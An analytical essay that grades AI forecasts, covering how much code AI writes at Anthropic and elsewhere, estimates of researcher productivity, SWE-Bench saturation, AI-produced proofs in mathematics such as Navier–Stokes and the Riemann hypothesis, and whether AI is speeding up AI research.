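The right score to use depends on the forecast. The standard harness measures progress from one model to the next more fairly. But a company that wants an automated researcher will surround its model with the best software it can write, so the higher score may better indicate what the company can achieve. Better software could bring a milestone forward without a larger training run. Forecasters who rely on compute alone would miss this, as would critics who test a model with poor software and conclude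 that it lacks the skill.

### How predictable is each kind of progress?

Loss is the most predictable measure if a developer runs careful experiments and keeps its methods fixed. An averaged index is the next most predictable. Its recent trend is a reasonable guide for about a year, but its change of pace in 2024 is a reason to use wide ranges for forecasts further ahead.

How well a benchmark score can be predicted depends mostly on whether smaller models already get some answers right. If they do, and the developer controls the conditions, a forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute can succeed. When smaller models get no answers right, the best method tested gives warning only across a two- to fourfold increase in compute, and only on some tasks. Forecasts that outsiders make by fitting a simple trend to published scores are likely to fail often.

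Whole jobs are the hardest to predict, and most milestone forecasts are about them. A job is a long chain of tasks, many of which no benchmark covers, and success depends on software, supervision and the correction of mistakes as well as on the model. None of these researchers tried to forecast when a model would be able to do a whole job. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but also to doubt anyone who is sure that the date is too early because today's models fail at some part of the work. When scores on the Word in Context benchmark did not improve with scale, GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design, but a model with eight times the compute was enough to raise them.

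## Has AI come to write 90% of code, and does that amount to human-level coding?

One forecast about programming has already come due. Amodei made it in March 2025, while speaking about AI and jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. The transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, shows that he made two forecasts and was much surer of one than of the other.

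Amodei said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". That is a firm forecast for June to September 2025. He added that, after a year, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it. Because he said only "may", this second forecast would not have been wrong even if people were still writing half of all code in March 2026.

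Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or how anyone would count it. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program is for, settle its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it is secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they had to do these tasks, though he thought AI would eventually do them too. So his 90% forecast, even if accurate, was not a forecast of an automated coder, which does all the programming in place of people.

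### How late was the forecast?

Taken literally, "the code" means all the code that anyone writes. The Information judged the forecast on this reading in September 2025 by asking Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, which gave the forecast an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI was writing about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that went into working products. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but better figures are also far below 90%. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. She also cites a study published in *Science* in January 2026, which attributed about 29% of American Python functions on GitHub to AI, and a smaller share in other countries. None of these figures covers exactly the right months, but the gap is so large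 that the forecast almost certainly failed.

It is harder to say whether the world has since reached 90%. A year after the forecast, the blogger John Gruber wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating more than 90% of new lines of code, but he gave no data. Anthropic has found that the share of GitHub projects with some activity by coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, but this measure counts a project whether the agent wrote one line or all of them.

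A more charitable reading limits the forecast to code merged at Anthropic, meaning code added to the shared codebase that its programmers or products use. Ryan Greenblatt graded the forecast on this reading in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025). He estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged, and about 90% on a minority of teams. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check his estimate.

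Amodei had claimed more than that in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. He recalled his forecast and said that within Anthropic and several companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true". Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei replied "on many teams", though not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer. Greenblatt thought the forecast was probably false, but he was more concerned by Amodei's failure to admit this clearly than by his excessive optimism.

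Anthropic's later figures are higher. In January 2026, a spokesperson told Nolan that AI was writing 70–90% of the company's code. In May, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines. It calls this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October.

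The September figure may not be comparable with the one for May. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also warns that no third party has verified several of the company's operating figures. If the two measures are roughly equivalent, AI's share of Anthropic's merged code reached 90% between January 2026, when the spokesperson's range first included that figure, and September 2026. That is four to 12 months after the latest date in the forecast.

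An even broader reading counts all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away. Greenblatt thought the AI-written share of Anthropic's code on this reading was probably closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025, and Anthropic's leaders have since put it at 90% or more. But nobody has published a measurement, and Greenblatt doubts that most people would understand the forecast this way.

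| Whose code | Share around September 2025 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Probably well under half | No measurement near 90% | Missed; date of arrival unknown |
| Anthropic's merged code | About 50% | Over 80% in May 2026; over 90% of "contributions" in September | Four to 12 months late |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate | On time or a few months late |
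| Code from some Anthropic teams | About 90% | 90% for the Claude Code team in January 2026 | On time, but a much weaker claim |

The hedged forecast, that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026, had come true for some engineers but not for the company as a whole. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in January that he had not written any code himself for more than two months. He put the figure for the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", but the spokesperson responded to that claim with a range of 70–90%.

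Greenblatt also scored the error. He took Amodei to mean that 90% would most likely arrive after about four and a half months, with a 65% chance of arriving within six, and he himself now expected it to take nine to 15 months. He guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, a unit that compares the probabilities two forecasters gave to what happened:

advantage in bits = log₂(first forecaster's probability ÷ second forecaster's probability)

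One bit means the better forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability. If Amodei gave a 35% chance that AI would not reach 90% within six months, someone who gave that outcome 70% scores one bit better. Even a critic who was 99% sure he was wrong scores only 1.5 bits better, so this one miss is limited evidence about Amodei's judgement. But these scores depend on Greenblatt's guess that Amodei was 65% confident. If "I think we'll be there" meant 90%, the forecaster who said 70% scores 2.8 bits better. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail but had not given probabilities beforehand.

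Measured by merged code, AI's share took 10 to 18 months to reach 90%, two to four times as long as the middle of Amodei's forecast range. But he was right that it would rise very quickly. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a first version of Claude Code. A sceptic who expected people to be writing most of Anthropic's code in mid-2026 would have been further off than he was.

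### From lines of code to work done

Even an accurate share is a poor measure of how much more work gets done. Suppose programmers write 100 lines a day, and AI then adds 900 lines a day that nobody would otherwise have written. AI writes 90% of the code but has replaced none of the programmers' lines. Gruber thinks something like this has happened, with people using AI to build apps and services that would not have existed without it.

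Anthropic's figures suggest that the share of code written by AI is no longer informative. Its prospectus reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of that, the remaining tenth would be 4.5 times an engineer's output in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work can't be typing that much. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for them to type no more than they did in 2024. So either the share is well above 90%, or other software generates much of the remainder, or the two figures count different things.

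The volume of code is a better starting point. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to calculate what eight times the code means for a researcher's total output. He used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

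Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Y is the researcher's output, C is the amount of code, and O is everything else, such as planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code is multiplied by M and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by M^β. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the middle of the answers people gave him, so eight times the code gives 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the output.

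This is more than a simple calculation of time saved would allow. If coding takes half of a researcher's day and becomes instantaneous, she can do the same mix of work in half the time, which at most doubles her output, including the code she produces. Eight times the code therefore means that researchers have changed the mix and now do projects that need far more code. Kwa's result depends on his assumption that they made this change because it helps their research.

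His answer hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other work. If substitution is difficult, coding must have become about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code, and researchers now have most of their time free for other things. If it is easy, a speed-up of about five times is enough, because researchers now spend over 80% of their time coding. Total output grows by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. The share of time originally spent coding, β, matters more. Output grows by a factor of only 1.9 if β is 30% instead of 50%, and by 4.3 if β is 70%.

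Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than important code. In this mixed-code model, he assumed that the speed-up for important code is the cube root of the speed-up for routine code. If routine code becomes 27 times faster to write, for example, important code becomes three times faster. Output then grows by a factor of 2.33 to 2.66, depending on how much coding time went to routine code before AI.

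AI-written code may also be wordier. In a 2025 trial, METR found that open-source developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, probably by a factor of between 1.22 and 2.57. Kwa uses a central figure of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which implies about twice the output under the mixed-code model. The wordiness estimate comes from ten developers and from models that were more than a year old when he used it. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI was already writing most of it, and he does not think the newer models are much wordier.

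| Assumption | Increase in comparable code | Increase in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|
| Every new line is worth as much as an old one | 8 times | 2.83 times |
| AI speeds up routine code more than important code | 8 times | 2.33 to 2.66 times |
| The same, and AI's code is 1.83 times wordier | 4.4 times | 1.84 to 2.08 times |
| AI's code is 1.5 times wordier, and about half of it has very little value | About 2.5 times | About 1.6 times |

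The last row applies the simple formula to figures from an objection by Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's. Rush agrees that AI could plausibly double a researcher's output, but he thinks Kwa put too much weight on one measure. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. He presents the note as his own opinion and acknowledges that others at METR disagree. He had Claude check the mathematics, but no other person checked it.

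The hardest question for outsiders to settle is how much of the new code is nearly worthless. Kwa has seen METR's staff use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Some researchers may also produce more code simply because it has become fun. But work that people would not otherwise have done can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years.

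The jump to 45 times makes the method harder to trust. The simple formula turns 45 into 6.7 times the output. However, Kwa's result was insensitive to substitution only because two effects in the mathematics happen to cancel out when the amount of code has grown about 7.4 times. At 45, the assumptions that had given 2.75 to 2.91 give 3.7 to 12. Kwa had also thought that AI made coding less than 23 times faster. If that limit still holds, his model implies that researchers now produce more than 12 times as much as before, far more than Anthropic's staff have reported. More likely, the newer lines are worth much less than the old ones, or the prospectus counts code differently from the June figures.

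### What programmers gain when someone measures it

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known attempt to measure AI's effect on programmers directly. METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Developers were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Their inexperience with the tools explains part of the slowdown, and the tools dated from early 2025, so the result does not show how productive programmers are with the models of late 2026. But the developers' misjudgment is a reason to be careful with any survey in which people estimate their own speed.

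METR has not been able to repeat the measurement with newer models because, as Kwa recounts, developers had become so unwilling to work without AI that it could no longer run a randomised trial. This suggests that they find the tools very useful. But the people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so the volunteers for any future trial would tend to be those who gain least. METR surveyed engineers and researchers instead, and they reported that AI roughly doubled their output.

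Anthropic's employees report larger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate such gains. In the trial, developers thought tasks took 20% less time when they took 20% more, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's factor of four to 2.7, and METR's factor of two to 1.3. People with a year's more experience may not make an error of the same size, but the adjusted figure for Anthropic is close to Kwa's estimate.

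Revenue is harder to inflate with worthless code. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and the company credits part of the increase to its staff's use of Claude. But revenue also rises when demand for an existing product grows, and Anthropic's product is in very high demand. Revenue per employee would probably have risen a lot even if the company's engineers had become no faster.

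These measurements and estimates are compatible with AI having doubled or even tripled what a programmer or researcher at a leading company can do. That would be a very large effect for a tool. It would still not make AI a replacement for the programmer, because each figure describes people working with AI. (How far a faster researcher speeds up AI research as a whole is a separate question, since research also depends on compute.)

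### Why SWE-Bench can no longer answer the question

For two years, many people used SWE-Bench to judge how close AI was to human-level programming. A model receives a real project's code and a bug report, writes a change, and passes if the project's tests then succeed.

The best score had reached 93.9% by May 2026, so the benchmark can no longer rank the leading models or measure how much better the next one is. Anthropic also notes that scores often level off below 100% because some problems are ambiguous or impossible to solve as written. A score close to 100% could even be a bad sign, because a model that passes an impossible problem may have memorised the answer. The bugs come from public projects whose programmers have already fixed them, so the solutions may be in the models' training data.

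Even a flawless version of SWE-Bench would leave out much of a programmer's work. In each task, someone has already noticed the bug, described it, designed the surrounding program and written the tests that define success. Amodei said programmers would still have to do much the same work. The tests also can't show whether a change will make the program harder to maintain a year later.

### What would establish an automated coder?

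Under the AI Futures Project's useful definition, a company has an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Each month since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its wage bill excluding share-based pay, Business Standard reports. Its workforce also grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. These figures cover all employees, and customer prices are not Anthropic's costs, so we can't tell from them whether it would give up its engineers or the AI first. But a company with an automated coder would have less reason to keep hiring programmers.

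Anthropic's evidence on how often Claude needs help is more relevant. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, so these figures call for some caution. The rise is large, but an engineer still has to notice and correct problems in about one session in four. If a project needed ten such sessions in a row and nobody could intervene, it would succeed about 6% of the time.

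People also still check the code. By June, human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company had a strong incentive to drop it if that was safe. Its automatic reviewer, also based on Claude, examines every proposed change. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. That is impressive, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but it would still have missed the other two thirds.

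A convincing test would compare AI working alone with people who use AI. A company could list the software projects it needed, before anyone knew which would prove difficult, and randomly assign half to ordinary teams with all their usual AI tools. An AI system would do the other half, given only the goal that a manager would give a team, and no programmer could write, correct or read the code. Outside judges would then compare how many projects each side finished, how long they took, how many faults appeared over the next six months and how easily other programmers could build on the results. If AI alone did as well across the company's whole range of projects, it would be an automated coder. This test would avoid METR's recruitment problem, because nobody would have to work without AI.

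Companies could publish simpler evidence sooner by reporting what share of merged changes no person had edited or reviewed, and how often they later had to undo one of those changes. Such evidence would help test a forecast Amodei made at Davos in January 2026. Nolan reports that he predicted AI might be six to 12 months away from doing "most or all" of software engineering from start to finish, a period that ends in January 2027. A company could claim "most" by counting lines of code, but to show "all" it would have to let AI finish its projects without programmers.

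## How close are AI systems to making scientific discoveries on their own?

Amodei was too optimistic about how soon AI would write most code. But in mathematics, OpenAI's models did far more in 2026 than the company had told people to expect.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Some readers accused him of hype, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI made a more modest forecast that November in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It expected AI "to be capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that it would have systems that could make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond, though it added that it could be wrong.

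OpenAI did not say how either forecast should be judged. It did not specify how small a "very small" discovery is, which science it would belong to or how much help the system could have. The forecast of larger discoveries in "2028 and beyond" has no end date, so their absence by any given year would not prove it wrong. Together, though, the two forecasts describe a pace, with minor results in 2026 and more important ones about two years later.

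Amodei made a much bolder forecast about biology in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, about a tenfold speed-up. That period begins only when powerful AI exists, so the forecast's deadline has not passed.

A discovery usually involves choosing a question worth asking, working out an answer, and running experiments if the answer depends on facts about the physical world. Other researchers then check the result and start to use it. An AI system can do one of these jobs very well while people do the rest.

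### Solving a problem that someone has already stated

The evidence is strongest for this part of the work, and nearly all of it comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version by September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A high score shows skill, but it is not a discovery because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

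In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August OpenAI had ten more results on long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding these ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

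In September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof gives an example in which a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

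International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into code that a computer could check. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6–10 million, based on the prices OpenAI charges for its best public model. That is at least 30,000 times the average cost of the ten earlier results.

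OpenAI began this work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Clay problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been getting close to an answer with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster believes OpenAI had learned which approach they were using. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Even if OpenAI heard nothing about the method, the rumour gave it reason to think the problem was within reach and worth spending millions of dollars on computing. The result is therefore imperfect evidence of what AI can do without guidance from mathematicians.

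OpenAI's next release is harder to explain in that way. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. In the prompt, the company told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took as much, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for each family of results.

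According to a ranking cited in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. One manuscript proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who proved it would have received "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Alpöge produced it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. Their positions determine how far the number of primes up to a given size differs from the usual estimate. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao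 had speculated not long before that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, and he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. The October manuscripts are better evidence of independent work than the Riemann proof, though the proof is the greater achievement.

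### Choosing the question

People chose the targets in all of these projects. The Clay institute published its list in 2000, OpenAI selected the 4,000 problems, and Alpöge set out to prove a 167-year-old conjecture. Choosing a good problem is a large part of a scientist's skill, and the models didn't have to do it because mathematicians had already spent many decades deciding which questions mattered.

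None of the 2026 results clearly includes the kind of great conjecture that Hassabis says an AGI must be able to make. The economist Joshua Gans, whom thezvi quotes, wrote that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, though he expected that to take "probably not all that much time".

In one modest example, a model departed from its instructions in a useful way. Before Alpöge's proof, Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a different new result about the Riemann zeta function, offered to write up the work as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude recognised that something it was not looking for was worth reporting, although the original question came from a person.

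OpenAI makes about the same distinction in its own goals. Fortune reported that its research intern would do well-defined tasks under human direction, whereas its automated researcher could set its own research questions. Models designed poor tests for METR, which is a reason to think that the step from intern to researcher will be hard.

### Experiments and open-ended research

A mathematician can work from a clearly stated problem and needs no equipment, but in most research the question is vaguer, and someone has to decide what to measure and whether the measurements support the conclusion.

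In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones. But the results fit METR's finding that models are weaker where a task calls for judgement.

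An example from biology is more contested. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, people had chosen the question and gathered much of the evidence before Claude contributed. Claude would still have helped, but the case would provide little evidence about whether AI can make a biological discovery on its own.

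### Getting the result accepted

Mathematicians traditionally accept a proof after experts have read it. Lean, the programming language that Alpöge and OpenAI used, lets a computer do much of the checking. The author rewrites the argument as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

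The kernel doesn't check whether the code proves the intended statement. If an author writes an easier statement by mistake, a valid proof of it will still pass, so someone has to compare the statement with the original problem. The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of the release, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two comparison tools showed that Alpöge's statement matched the definition already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed that the main theorems depended on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

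The other results have had less thorough checks:

| Result | Part played by people | Checks reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | Chose the problem and set up the agents | The Lean code compiles, and mathematicians generally believe the proof |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Chose about 4,000 problems, wrote the prompt and organised the results | Lean versions of about 42% of the main results in October; three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised |
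| Buckmaster and Alpöge's Navier–Stokes paper, November 2026 | Two mathematicians worked with AI throughout | No outside confirmation by late November |
| Alpöge's Riemann proof, November 2026 | Chose the approach and steered the work | Outside groups certified the statement and the proof |

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after the release, when someone found a sign error in a proof (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). That is an impressively small number, but one day is not long enough to find subtle mistakes in hundreds of papers, and other experts had not reviewed all of the work. Checking a proof with the software Lean also doesn't show that the result is new or important.

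Buckmaster and Alpöge's paper is about a harder version of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which no outside force pushes the fluid. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard this version as the real problem. The proof depends on a numerical calculation that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released when they posted the paper.

Even a certified proof may teach mathematicians very little at first. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166 pages on Navier–Stokes. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said "we just don't know what the proof is". He and others explain in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this matters because almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, and mathematicians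 hoped that a proof would give them ideas to use elsewhere.

They have begun to extract those ideas. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that by the end of November one team had cut the 17 million lines of code to about 76,000 and judged the shorter version correct. If so much of the code was unnecessary, its length is a poor guide to how hard the argument will be to understand.

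Official recognition will take longer. The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. It therefore could not award the prize before December 2028, even if a journal had published the proof in December 2026. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that its rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

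Some mathematicians object to how the companies work as well as to what they publish. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI and described the mass publication as a show of power. OpenAI's independent advisory group had asked AI companies to publish promptly, disclose the models, prompts and computing they used, and avoid using breakthroughs as marketing. For the October release, OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had tried, which answers Willison's complaint about its August results.

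### Which forecasts have come true?

OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries in 2026 has come true on almost any definition. The main exception is a definition that requires the AI to choose the question as well as answer it, which OpenAI's wording does not. The forecast can more fairly be criticized as far too low. OpenAI based it on what its "research progress appears to indicate", yet within a year one of its models had solved a problem that mathematicians had studied for about 90 years. Superforecasters also underestimated the pace, giving only a 10% chance that another Clay problem would be solved by the end of the year.

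In mathematics, the "more significant discoveries" that OpenAI forecast for 2028 and beyond arrived about two years early. The forecast can still be true, since OpenAI said only that it would have such systems in that period, but it would have badly misled a reader who used it to plan. The original date is defensible if a discovery counts only once the field has formally accepted it, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's waiting period runs to the end of 2028 at the earliest. AI systems have made no comparable discoveries in laboratory science.

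Altman's forecast of "novel insights" is harder to judge, because the phrase can mean new results or new ideas. The new results are beyond dispute. As for new ideas, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many things people had already toyed with. His first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of that proof was a conceptual breakthrough. If "novel insights" means new ideas, the forecast is still undecided with a few weeks of 2026 left.

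### Why mathematics may be ahead of other sciences

Mathematics is unusually suitable for AI because programs such as Lean can check proofs automatically. A model can produce thousands of flawed arguments and waste only computing time if the program rejects them. These checks also supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs, and they let mathematicians trust a proof without trusting the model that produced it or the company that developed the model. Medicine and materials science have no equivalent of Lean, so researchers still have to test whether a drug works, however persuasive the explanation of why it should.

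Laboratory work also takes time that intelligence can't simply remove. Amodei made this point himself in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he listed five things that limit what even a very intelligent system can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** In some fields the facts required to choose between theories do not exist yet.
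- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Constraints from people.** Clinical trials, laws and habits slow down even good ideas.
- **The laws of physics.** No amount of intelligence allows a signal to travel faster than light.

These limits could keep progress well below the tenfold speedup that Amodei himself forecasts. Suppose, as a made-up example, that developing a drug takes three years of thinking and design and seven years of experiments and trials. If AI made the thinking and design instantaneous, the project would still take seven years, so progress would be only about 1.4 times faster. To make progress ten times faster, AI would have to cut the whole project to one year, which would mean speeding up most of the experiments, running them side by side or making them unnecessary.

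Amodei expected AI to eventually find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing animal tests with laboratory methods and by making clinical trials more efficient. That is possible, but it makes his biology forecast depend on regulators, hospitals and equipment as well as on models, and the mathematical results of 2026 can't test those parts of it.

### The case that other fields will follow

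People who expect the rest of science to follow can point to how quickly mathematics changed. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, told Sky News that AI had gone within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax. Someone who concluded from the models' weaknesses in January that they could not do original mathematics would have been wrong by the autumn. People who point to the models' weaknesses in biology now could also turn out to be wrong.

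AI systems have also made progress outside pure mathematics. OpenAI's October release included results in quantum computing and the physics of large systems of particles, and the physicist Isaac Kim called the list "shocking". Researchers in these fields already state many of their problems as theorems, so AI can work on them as it does on problems in pure mathematics.

Another argument concerns the manuscripts without a Lean version, which made up more than half of the main results when OpenAI published them. Mathematicians had strong reasons to look for errors. If experts find most of these proofs correct, the argument goes, the model must be good at checking its own reasoning without Lean. It could use that skill in fields that have no program like Lean. The argument will become much stronger or weaker as experts finish reviewing the proofs.

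Better mathematics may also speed up other sciences indirectly. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) names medicine and engineering among the fields that could benefit. But it can take a lot of further work to turn a theorem into a practical gain. One of OpenAI's manuscripts improves a result on multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that make up most of the calculation in AI. It lowers the best known exponent, which describes how the work grows with the size of the grid, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling the grid's width and height then increases the work by a factor of 4.8 instead of 5.2. Commentators called this a huge advance, but nobody had yet found a case in which the method was faster in practice.

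Understanding AI considers it a real possibility that mathematical skill does not transfer at all, so that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The results in physics and computer science make a complete lack of transfer unlikely. They give good reason to expect more discoveries on questions that researchers can settle by proof or calculation, but much weaker reason to expect the decades of progress in biology that Amodei forecasts to arrive on schedule, because even a drug that an AI system designs quickly still has to go through trials in people.

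## Is AI speeding up AI research, and what could slow it down?

AI research needs people, chips and electricity, but it doesn't need patients or slow-growing cells, so AI could speed it up sooner than it speeds up medicine. Most forecasts for 2027 and 2028 depend on whether AI speeds up AI research. A milestone that would take 24 months at the present pace would take 12 if the pace doubled now and 18 if it doubled after a year. If a chip shortage halved the pace instead, the milestone would take 48 months.

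Past trends already include some of AI's contribution to AI research. AI helped build the models behind METR's recent time horizons, which may be one reason those horizons have doubled about every four months. A forecaster who extends that trend and then divides the wait by AI's current speed-up counts the same help twice. The trend's dates will be too late if AI's contribution grows faster than it did while the trend was forming, and too early if that contribution levels off, chips or money run short, or companies stop work.

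### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works on clearly specified tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

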